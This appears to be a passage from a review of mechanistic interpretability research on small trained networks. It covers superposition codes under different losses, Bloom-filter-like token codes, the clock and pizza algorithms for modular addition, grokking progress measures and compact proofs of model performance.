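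The network had two further parts, meant to make it more like a transformer. A fixed random matrix $E$ mapped the 100 features to random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual path carried the resulting vector past the neurons to the output, where a dot product with each direction read the features back. The target was $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the residual path was supposed to supply $x$ and the neurons the ReLUs.

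But a hundred random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual path supplies $E^\top E x$ instead of $x$. To hit the target, the neurons have to supply

$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - E^\top E x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E.$$

The entries of $M$ are the negated overlaps between directions, typically about 0.03 in size. So the neurons also had to add a small linear mixture of all the other features to every output. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) showed that this unintended mixture accounts for the network's advantage.

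An extra term in the target can make the task easier, as an example with two features and one neuron shows. Suppose only one feature is active at a time. Without mixing, the network can fit one feature's target and ignore the other, for an average error of 1/12. Now add half of each feature to the other's target, which is far stronger mixing than in the real network. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, both targets now have the same linear part, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which makes them more alike. If the neuron computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and both outputs are ¾$h$, the average error falls to 1/16.

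Something similar seems to have happened in the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' directions were concentrated in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with the 50 largest eigenvalues, where the mixing strengthens the linear part of the target. The gain grew with the size of $M$ and vanished when they removed $M$.

Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether mixing merely helped training find a good solution that would work without mixing. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean task, and its advantage disappeared there too. They also built a network directly from a factorization of $M$. Its loss followed a similar pattern but was higher than the trained network's.

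Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism of the original network remains unknown. But the central finding held up when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the clean experiment a year later with the usual squared error. The network again handled half of the features and ignored the other half.

### Changing the loss

Lucius Bushnaq had suggested trying a different loss, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*) trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of its square. They removed the residual path and the random matrix, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so about two were active per input. This time the network learned all 100 features about equally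 well.

The case of two features and one neuron shows why the exponent in the loss matters. Suppose there is no mixing and one feature is active, with a positive value $v$. A network that uses the neuron only for the first feature makes no error when that feature is active and an error of $v$ when the second one is, so its average loss with exponent $q$ is $v^q/2$. A network that uses the neuron for both features can set both outputs to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both outputs are then wrong by $v/2$, for a loss of $2(v/2)^q$.

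With $q = 2$, both losses are $v^2/2$, so sharing does not reduce the squared error. With $q = 4$, the loss is $v^4/2$ for ignoring a feature and $v^4/8$ for sharing. Sharing has the lower loss for every exponent above 2, because higher powers weight one large error more heavily than several small ones.

The experiments followed the same pattern. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly a network's errors were spread across features by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. A network that computes half its features perfectly and the rest not at all scores 1, and the networks trained with squared error scored 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 2, the scores were between 0.028 and 0.046, and they barely changed across ten random starts.

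The trained network's fourth-power loss was also much lower than solutions without sharing can reach. A solution that handles half the features and outputs zero for the rest has 28 times the trained network's loss, or 26 times if it outputs a constant instead of zero. A random network has 56 times the trained network's loss.

The networks of Elhage and colleagues shared neurons under ordinary squared error, probably because they had a ReLU and a bias on the output, which could remove small false signals. The output here is a plain weighted sum, so every false signal counts toward the loss. Whether a network computes in superposition can depend on the loss and on details of the architecture, even if the number of neurons and the sparsity stay the same.

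### The code the network learned

In the new network, most input weights are close to −0.02 and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features. An active feature with a positive value therefore switches on its own small group of neurons, which works as a codeword for that feature. The output weights, which read the features back, are close to the best linear inverse of the input weights.

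Spreading features over several neurons makes the false signals weaker but more numerous. Suppose each feature uses five neurons, each neuron is shared by ten features, and no two features share more than one neuron. If the network reads a feature by averaging its five neurons, then one active feature disturbs the readings of 45 others by a fifth of its own value. For a value of 1, the squares of these errors add up to 45/25 = 1.8, while their fourth powers add up to only 45/625, or about 0.07. Ignoring the feature would give an error of 1 by either measure. The trained network reduces the errors further by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of the correct value.

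Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by taking the activation values that one feature produced on its neurons and placing them on the neurons of another feature. If the group of neurons identifies the feature, the network should then output the second feature. They tested all pairs with codewords of equal length, and it did so for every one.

They also tried to rebuild the network from a short description. They kept the list of which neurons belong to which feature, but replaced the weights with a formula that has three adjustable numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output. The loss rose by only 13%. Replacing the learned groups of neurons with random ones gave a loss 1.9 times that of the trained network. But when the groups were designed to be the same size, spread evenly over the neurons and overlap as little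 as possible, the loss was only 12% higher than the trained network's. So it matters little which neurons a feature gets, as long as the groups overlap very little.

The remaining 12 or 13% is harder to explain. The large weights vary in size, and making them uniform hurts performance. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron serves the same number of features.

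### Other tasks, other codes

The learned code resembles the sparse random connections that Hänni and colleagues used to prove that a layer can compute every AND. But when Newgas (2025) trained a model on ANDs in *Compressed Computation*, it learned a different construction from the one in the proof.

In the absolute-value network, a single narrow layer limits both how much the network can store and how much it can compute. Newgas separated the two limits by giving every input and output its own dimension, so that only the number of neurons was limited. The standard network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs.

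In the proved construction, each neuron connects to only a small share of the inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron had a substantial weight from every input. These weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which input got which. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their values are:

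| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last columns, subtract the two in the middle and multiply by four, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but each group contains many neurons, so averaging removes most of it. Every neuron contributes to every AND, and this remained true even when the network had 4,950 neurons, enough for a separate one for each pair.

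Sparse connections made the errors easier to bound in the proof, but that is no reason for training to produce them. Newgas's approximate calculation gives a noise variance proportional to $k^2/m$ for the learned circuit and about $k/\sqrt{m}$ for the proved construction, ignoring logarithms, so the learned circuit has less noise if there are enough neurons and few active inputs. With ten or more active inputs, training often failed to find the learned circuit. Some networks then added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4. In others, training changed only the readout and left the input weights at their random starting values.

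Other trained networks look more like the hand-made designs. In 2025, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, with Dan Alistarh, trained small networks to compute logical formulas made of ANDs. According to Shi and colleagues, they could trace how the networks did this from the signs of the learned weights. If two inputs both have positive weights to the same group of neurons, that group can compute their AND. This resembles Adler and Shavit's own construction, which assigns a set of neurons to each AND. The method needs only the weights and knowledge of what the inputs mean, so it doesn't require running the network on examples or training a sparse autoencoder.

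Training also produced codewords in a third task. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) gave a network the sum of a few tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number. Tokens are the words or word pieces that a language model processes. The network had to output equal probabilities for exactly those tokens, out of a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The input weights again fell into two clusters, so each token had its own set of neurons. The large output weights matched these sets exactly.

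Gibson compares the result to a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set in little space. Each item is assigned a few bits in a list, and adding the item to the set switches them on. An item counts as being in the set if all its bits are on. Items in the set always pass this test, but an item outside it sometimes passes too, because other items have switched on all its bits. With 50 bits and five per item, three items switch on at most 15, and the chance that another item's five bits are all among them is at most about 1 in 700.

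The trained network made the same kind of mistake. It usually gave nearly equal probabilities to the right tokens, but occasionally included one extra token. In the cases Gibson examined, the active tokens together covered all of the extra token's neurons. Overlap among the active tokens makes false alarms less likely, contrary to the usual intuition about interference, because the tokens then cover fewer neurons in total. Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities were so nearly equal, and writes that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

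### What the different tests can show

Everyone in the dispute over the 50 neurons agreed that the original network had a lower loss than a network that handled half the features, but they disagreed about what this meant. A lower loss shows that a network does something useful that the baseline does not, but whether this is the computation of interest has to be checked separately. Removing the mixing term was a way to check this without knowing the weights.

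As the previous section explained, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. A probe can also miss features that a better linear readout could identify. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compared fitted probes with the output layers of small networks trained with the fourth-power loss, measuring how many features could be active at once before the readout stopped reliably identifying all of them. At a width of 400, the output layers could handle two more active features than the probes. The output layers are also linear, so an equally good probe existed, but the fitting procedure had not found it.

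The same experiments show how much a linear readout can recover from an untrained code. The paper measured how many features can be active before some feature can no longer be detected reliably by any linear readout. With twice as many features as dimensions, networks trained with the fourth-power loss could handle four active features at width 50 and ten at width 400. Random directions allowed three and eight at the same widths. With squared error, the worst feature was unreadable by the time two were active. The choice of loss matters, but most of what can be read from the better networks could also be read from a random code.

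Moving activations between neurons is a stronger test than either of these, because it changes the network's internal state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The test showed that the network's output layer uses the codewords, but it covers only one network with a single hidden layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but for that version they checked only that the errors were spread evenly. They do not know whether similar codes would appear in networks with several layers, or whether such networks would also learn the error correction that Hänni and colleagues needed. Because they now know how the small network works, their next step is to use it as Braun and colleagues intended, to check whether methods for splitting up a network's weights find the right answer.

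## How does a trained network add modulo 113?

Power and colleagues found that a network that grokked modular addition had arranged the numbers in a circle, but they did not know how it used the circle. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights of one such network. Knowing the algorithm also let them watch it form during the long period when the network seemed to have only memorized its training data.

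### The task and the network

The network receives three tokens: two numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 112, and an equals sign. It has to output $a + b$ modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

The network is a one-layer transformer. An embedding matrix turns each number into a vector with 128 entries. Four attention heads then carry information about $a$ and $b$ to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors from the number positions, with weights that depend on the numbers. The result passes through 512 ReLU neurons, called the MLP. An output matrix turns the neurons' values into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. If one answer's logit exceeds another's by $x$, the network assigns the first answer $e^x$ times the probability of the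 second. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer.

Each training step used all the training pairs, and weight decay kept the weights small. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps and approached 100% only after about 10,000.

### Adding by rotating

Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. Then 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0 degrees. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle of 17. 17 is the right answer because 60 + 70 = 130 = 113 + 17.

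The network stores an angle as its sine and cosine. It can also place the numbers so that counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle several times. The number of turns is the frequency $f$, and the angle of $a$ is then $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi f/113$. For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

1. The embedding supplies $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$.
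2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$
3. The output matrix gives each candidate answer $c$ the score
$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c.$$

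The last step needs only a weighted sum, because $\cos\omega c$ and $\sin\omega c$ are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

For 60 + 70 at frequency 1, the cosine and sine are −0.98 and −0.19 for 60, and −0.73 and −0.68 for 70. Step 2 gives 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59 for the cosine of the sum and 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81 for its sine. These are also the cosine and sine of 17's angle, so candidate 17 scores 0.59² + 0.81², which is 1 up to rounding.

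The candidates 16 and 18 score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Since 113 is prime, choosing another frequency only changes which two candidates come that close. At frequency 14, for instance, the two are 8 away from the right answer.

The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the scores for 60 + 70 are:

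| Candidate | $f=14$ | $f=35$ | $f=41$ | $f=42$ | $f=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Candidate 25 nearly ties with 17 at frequency 14, but frequency 35 rules it out. The best wrong answers are now 33 and 1, at 2.59 each, so the gap has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41. To make the right answer a thousand times as likely as the runner-up, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500, which requires large weights. With these five frequencies, a factor of 3 is enough. (The trained network gives 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the others, so its actual gaps differ a little.)

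### Where the multiplication happens

Step 2 is the difficult one, because a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot multiply two inputs. An attention head can, because its weights also depend on the inputs. In this network, a head's weight on $a$ is close to $½ + g(a) - g(b)$, where $g$ is a wave at a single frequency, and its weight on $b$ is the remainder. If $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are the vectors it averages, the result is

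$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(a)+v(b)\big) + \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big).$$

Multiplying out the second part gives terms such as $g(a)v(b)$, a wave in $a$ times a wave in $b$.

Two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite weight patterns at frequency 42, so their products cancel, and together they just amplify the embeddings at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these two heads to make up for it.

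The neurons therefore have to produce the products at the other frequencies. Any function with a suitable bend can do this to some extent. Squaring is the simplest example, since $(\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b)^2$ contains the term $2\cos\omega a\cos\omega b$. It is less obvious how ReLU neurons produce the products, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain this.

### Evidence from the weights and from deletions

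Any function on the numbers 0 to 112 can be written as a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies, which form the Fourier basis. An arbitrary lookup table would need nearly all of these frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues rewrote the embedding matrix in this basis, only six frequencies were noticeably large, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a similar concentration in a transformer trained modulo 97, where five components, one of them the constant, contained 98.5% of the embedding's total squared size. In simpler networks without attention, the top five contained about 75%.

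The output side matches. The matrix that takes the 512 neurons to the 113 logits is almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. Each wave comes with a direction in the space of neuron activations. If the account is right, a reading along the direction for $\cos\omega c$ should give a multiple of $\cos\omega(a+b)$. For frequency 14, the reading was mainly

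$$44.6\cos\omega a\cos\omega b - 43.6\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$

which is the addition formula with nearly equal coefficients. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Most individual neurons also work at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a nine-term formula explained more than 85% of the variance. Its terms are a constant, the sine and cosine of $\omega a$ and $\omega b$, and the four products of a wave in $a$ with a wave in $b$. These neurons cluster by frequency. The 44 neurons at frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost only through waves of that frequency.

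A formula can fit most of the variance and still miss something the network needs. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss again:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their nine-term formulas | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the neurons' waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
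| Delete everything from the logits except the key frequencies | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output matrix reads | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Deleting everything except those directions improves the network's performance. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network depends on the waves and that most of the rest is noise.

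Four more networks with the same design and different random starts also used the algorithm, each with its own three or four key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues then varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data, and every network that generalized with weight decay used the algorithm. The predicted waves sometimes fit less well, explaining 64% of the variance in the logits of a network that was trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two frequencies. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had embeddings that were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

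### What happens before the sudden improvement

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the key frequencies at each point in training. They defined two quantities for this, and to compute either one, they first rewrote the logits as waves in $a$ and $b$.

The restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It is low if those waves are enough to solve the task. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit those pairs without those frequencies. A memorized table should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should hardly affect it.

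The two measures divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorization, up to step 1,400.** The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the test loss and the restricted loss stay high. The network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** The training and test losses hardly change, so from the outside nothing seems to happen. But the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, because the network is gradually replacing its memorized answers with the algorithm. The total size of the weights also falls.
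- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** The excluded loss levels off, the weights shrink sharply, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The sudden improvement thus comes after most of the algorithm is in place. Until cleanup, the remains of the memorized solution add noise to the logits for unseen pairs. Removing that noise by hand makes the network generalize earlier.

The boundaries between the phases are less sharp than their names suggest. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, analyzed saved copies of the same network from a public training run. At step 9,400, the network already got 51% of the test pairs right. The five key frequencies accounted for 10% of the variation in the logits at step 5,400 and 90% at step 11,400, well into cleanup. That share can grow because the waves get stronger or because everything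 else gets weaker, so it doesn't cleanly separate the last two phases.

Weight decay drives the change. Without it or another form of regularization, the network never generalized and its excluded loss never rose. The amount of data also matters. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalized without a delay, and with 20% or less, it had not generalized after 40,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while the algorithm takes the same weight for any number of examples. Grokking occurs at intermediate amounts of data, where the algorithm takes only slightly less weight than memorizing.

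*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes a somewhat different sequence in a network without attention that adds modulo 23. Its memorized solution already consisted of growing waves, though each neuron mixed many frequencies. This solution also got an unseen pair right if the training data contained the same two numbers in reverse order. In the first of two generalization stages, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the weights as a whole kept growing. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights instead shrank while the algorithm formed.

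The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. It also notes the measures' usual limitation, that researchers derive them from the finished mechanism and apply them afterward. Researchers can avoid choosing the key frequencies in advance by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, but they still have to know that frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

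### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda and colleagues say that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition that way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues disagree in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They point out that the earlier work described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The nine-term formulas came from fitting the neurons' outputs on the full set of pairs, so they summarize those outputs without explaining how the neurons produce them.

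To assess this objection, we need a standard for how much of a network an explanation covers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes one. We can always prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs by running it on all of them, which requires no understanding but a great deal of computation. If we know how the network works, we should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less computation. The proof has to assume the worst about anything we don't understand, so gaps in the explanation either lower the accuracy we can prove or make the proof longer.

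They tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have an attention head but no MLP. They attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%.

A second proof relied on a fact about this architecture. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. Checking the simple inputs took about $2^{25}$ operations and proved an accuracy of 95%. The proofs that used the whole explanation took about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them proved only 70%.

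The networks' true accuracy is 99.92%, so the explanation and the way the proof uses it account for the roughly 30 percentage points missing from that last figure. The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. For example, Gross and colleagues could approximate each of several matrices well by a very simple one. The real errors stayed small when they multiplied the matrices, but nobody could explain why without doing the whole multiplication. So the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way, which made the bound useless.

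Other researchers have applied this standard to networks that learn operations other than addition. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to argue that previous explanations of those networks were incomplete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, uses a related criterion in *AlgZoo*, where explaining a trained network amounts to estimating its loss from its mechanism.

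### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition, using a simpler network that adds modulo 59. Its attention always gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight, so the neurons receive the average of the two embeddings. At each frequency, this average contains

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b) = \cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},$$

where $\omega$ is now $2\pi f/59$, and a similar expression for the sine. The sum $a+b$ is already there, but at half the required angle and multiplied by a factor that depends on $a-b$. The neurons therefore have to double the angle. (Researchers call this variant the pizza algorithm, and the one described above the clock algorithm.)

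A ReLU can double an angle because it cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the resulting curve contains faster waves:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos x) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos x + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2x - \dots$$

The network has to keep the $\cos 2x$ term and get rid of the others. Write $s$ for the half angle $\omega(a+b)/2$ and leave out the factor that depends on $a-b$. Each neuron then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(s+\phi))$, where $\phi$ is the neuron's own shift, or phase. Yip and colleagues found that its output weight for candidate $c$ is close to a multiple of $\cos(\omega c + 2\phi)$, with exactly twice the phase. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons cancels the unwanted terms. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

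$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\phi)\big)\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height depends on the neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of its weights.

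Yip and colleagues measured the error of this approximation by trying every input, and found that it was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They then proved an upper bound on the error without trying every input, in time proportional to the number of weights. The proof uses the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. The resulting bound was between 48% and 70%. This shows that the explanation captures something real, since without it the error could be 100% or more, but the bound is more than ten times the true error. It is so loose because the proof adds up the sizes of the errors for all the rectangles, while in the network overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. Nobody has found a short argument for why they cancel so well.

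They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. In those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The attempt also revealed a part of the mechanism that earlier work had missed. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the center, so the factor $\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero and the signal almost disappears. Yet the network's logits showed little of this weakness. A formula without the factor explained 98% of their variance, while one with it explained only 86%.

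The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It contributes a term proportional to

$$-\cos\omega(a-b)\,\cos\omega(a+b-c),$$

which supports the right answer most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides. An analysis that kept only each neuron's largest wave would have discarded this correction as noise.

### Perfect answers from imperfect multiplication

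He and colleagues found the same doubled phases in their network and tested which part of the ReLU matters. If the phases are evenly spread, the $x/2$ in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$ should cancel, leaving only the $|x|/2$. After training a network with ReLUs, they replaced the ReLUs with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, and the network still got every answer right. With $x$ or $x^3$, which have no part that is symmetric around zero, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the rate of random guessing.

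They also calculated exactly what an idealized version of the network computes, with squaring in place of the ReLU and every frequency equally represented. For 60 + 70 modulo 113, this network would give 17 a score of 55.5 and most other candidates −1. But 7 and 27, which are 60 + 60 and 70 + 70 modulo 113, would each score 27.25. These false peaks come from the factor that depends on $a-b$, and no arrangement of phases removes them. When the weights are large, the false peaks get almost no probability, because the probabilities depend exponentially on the scores.

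The MLP in the original modulo-113 network isn't an exact multiplier either. Fuentes and colleagues fed it inputs between the 113 points it had seen in training. With exact multiplication, moving one input around a tiny circle would move the output around a circle too. In the trained network, the output typically followed an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. In some places the output went around in the opposite direction, and at frequency 42 this happened at about a fifth of the points tested. The network still gets all 12,769 sums right. In a copy saved at training step 9,400, the amount of distortion at a given pair of inputs was almost unrelated to how far the network scored the right answer above the others.

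## Why does training arrive at waves, and do other tasks give the same answer?

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in every network that generalized with weight decay, but those networks had very similar designs. Later researchers varied the architecture and the operation, many of them to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, an explanation of one network should carry over to others; otherwise, researchers need to explain each network separately.

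### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed so that both numbers always got equal weight. Both versions placed the numbers on circles. The version with ordinary attention then used the clock algorithm, which adds the angles, while the other used the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points.

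A clock face shows why averaging works. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the center, which passes halfway between 12 and 1. Pairs that add to 2 have their midpoints on a line through 1, 15 degrees further round. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc into thin slices, like a pizza.

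The clock algorithm has to multiply waves in $a$ by waves in $b$, while the pizza algorithm adds them, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) stresses. The angle doubling that follows needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For instance, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$.

At each frequency, the two algorithms give candidate $c$ these scores:

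$$\text{clock: } \cos\omega(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center, and it causes the weakness on opposite pairs that Yip and colleagues later studied. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs.

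They then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, on different circles.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Such looping curves can arise when waves of different frequencies combine, so some of these networks may also have used waves.

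### Is it one algorithm after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. The algorithm they propose resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

That theorem splits a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders of a sum modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine the sum modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer is in both {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}, and the only number below 91 in both sets is 10. Mathematicians call such sets cosets.

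A prime modulus like 59 can't be split this way, but a single wave still picks out a similar set of numbers. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 17 × 7 = 119 places around a circle of 59 places, which is two full turns plus one place. The nearest neighbors of 0 on this circle are therefore 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A neuron whose wave peaks at 0 is positive for the 29 numbers closest to 0 on the circle, counting 0 itself. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Other frequencies give other sets, and when the network combines them, the correct answer scores highest.

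They also worked out how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $r$ frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, then with probability at least $q$ the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, provided that

$$r > \frac{2\ln P - 2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $P = 113$, six frequencies are enough for a gap of a tenth with 90% probability. A $P$ ten times as large needs only about two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $P$, whether the networks used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or no attention. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as the theory suggests.

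This is good evidence that waves are common to many designs. But the definition of an approximate coset allows a run of neighbors of almost any length, so a neuron with a single wave satisfies it almost automatically. The shared description also leaves out how a network combines $a$ and $b$, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Whether they are "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the explanation should include.

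The trigonometric method also appears in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures of the letters A to W to stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and trained the model to draw the letter for the sum of two others. With one fixed picture per letter, the model grokked and relied mainly on four frequencies. Its attention weights supplied one factor of each product and the vectors they multiplied supplied the other, much as in the clock algorithm. With 256 pictures per letter, the model determined the sum early in denoising and used the later steps to fill in the details of the picture.

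### Operations where order matters

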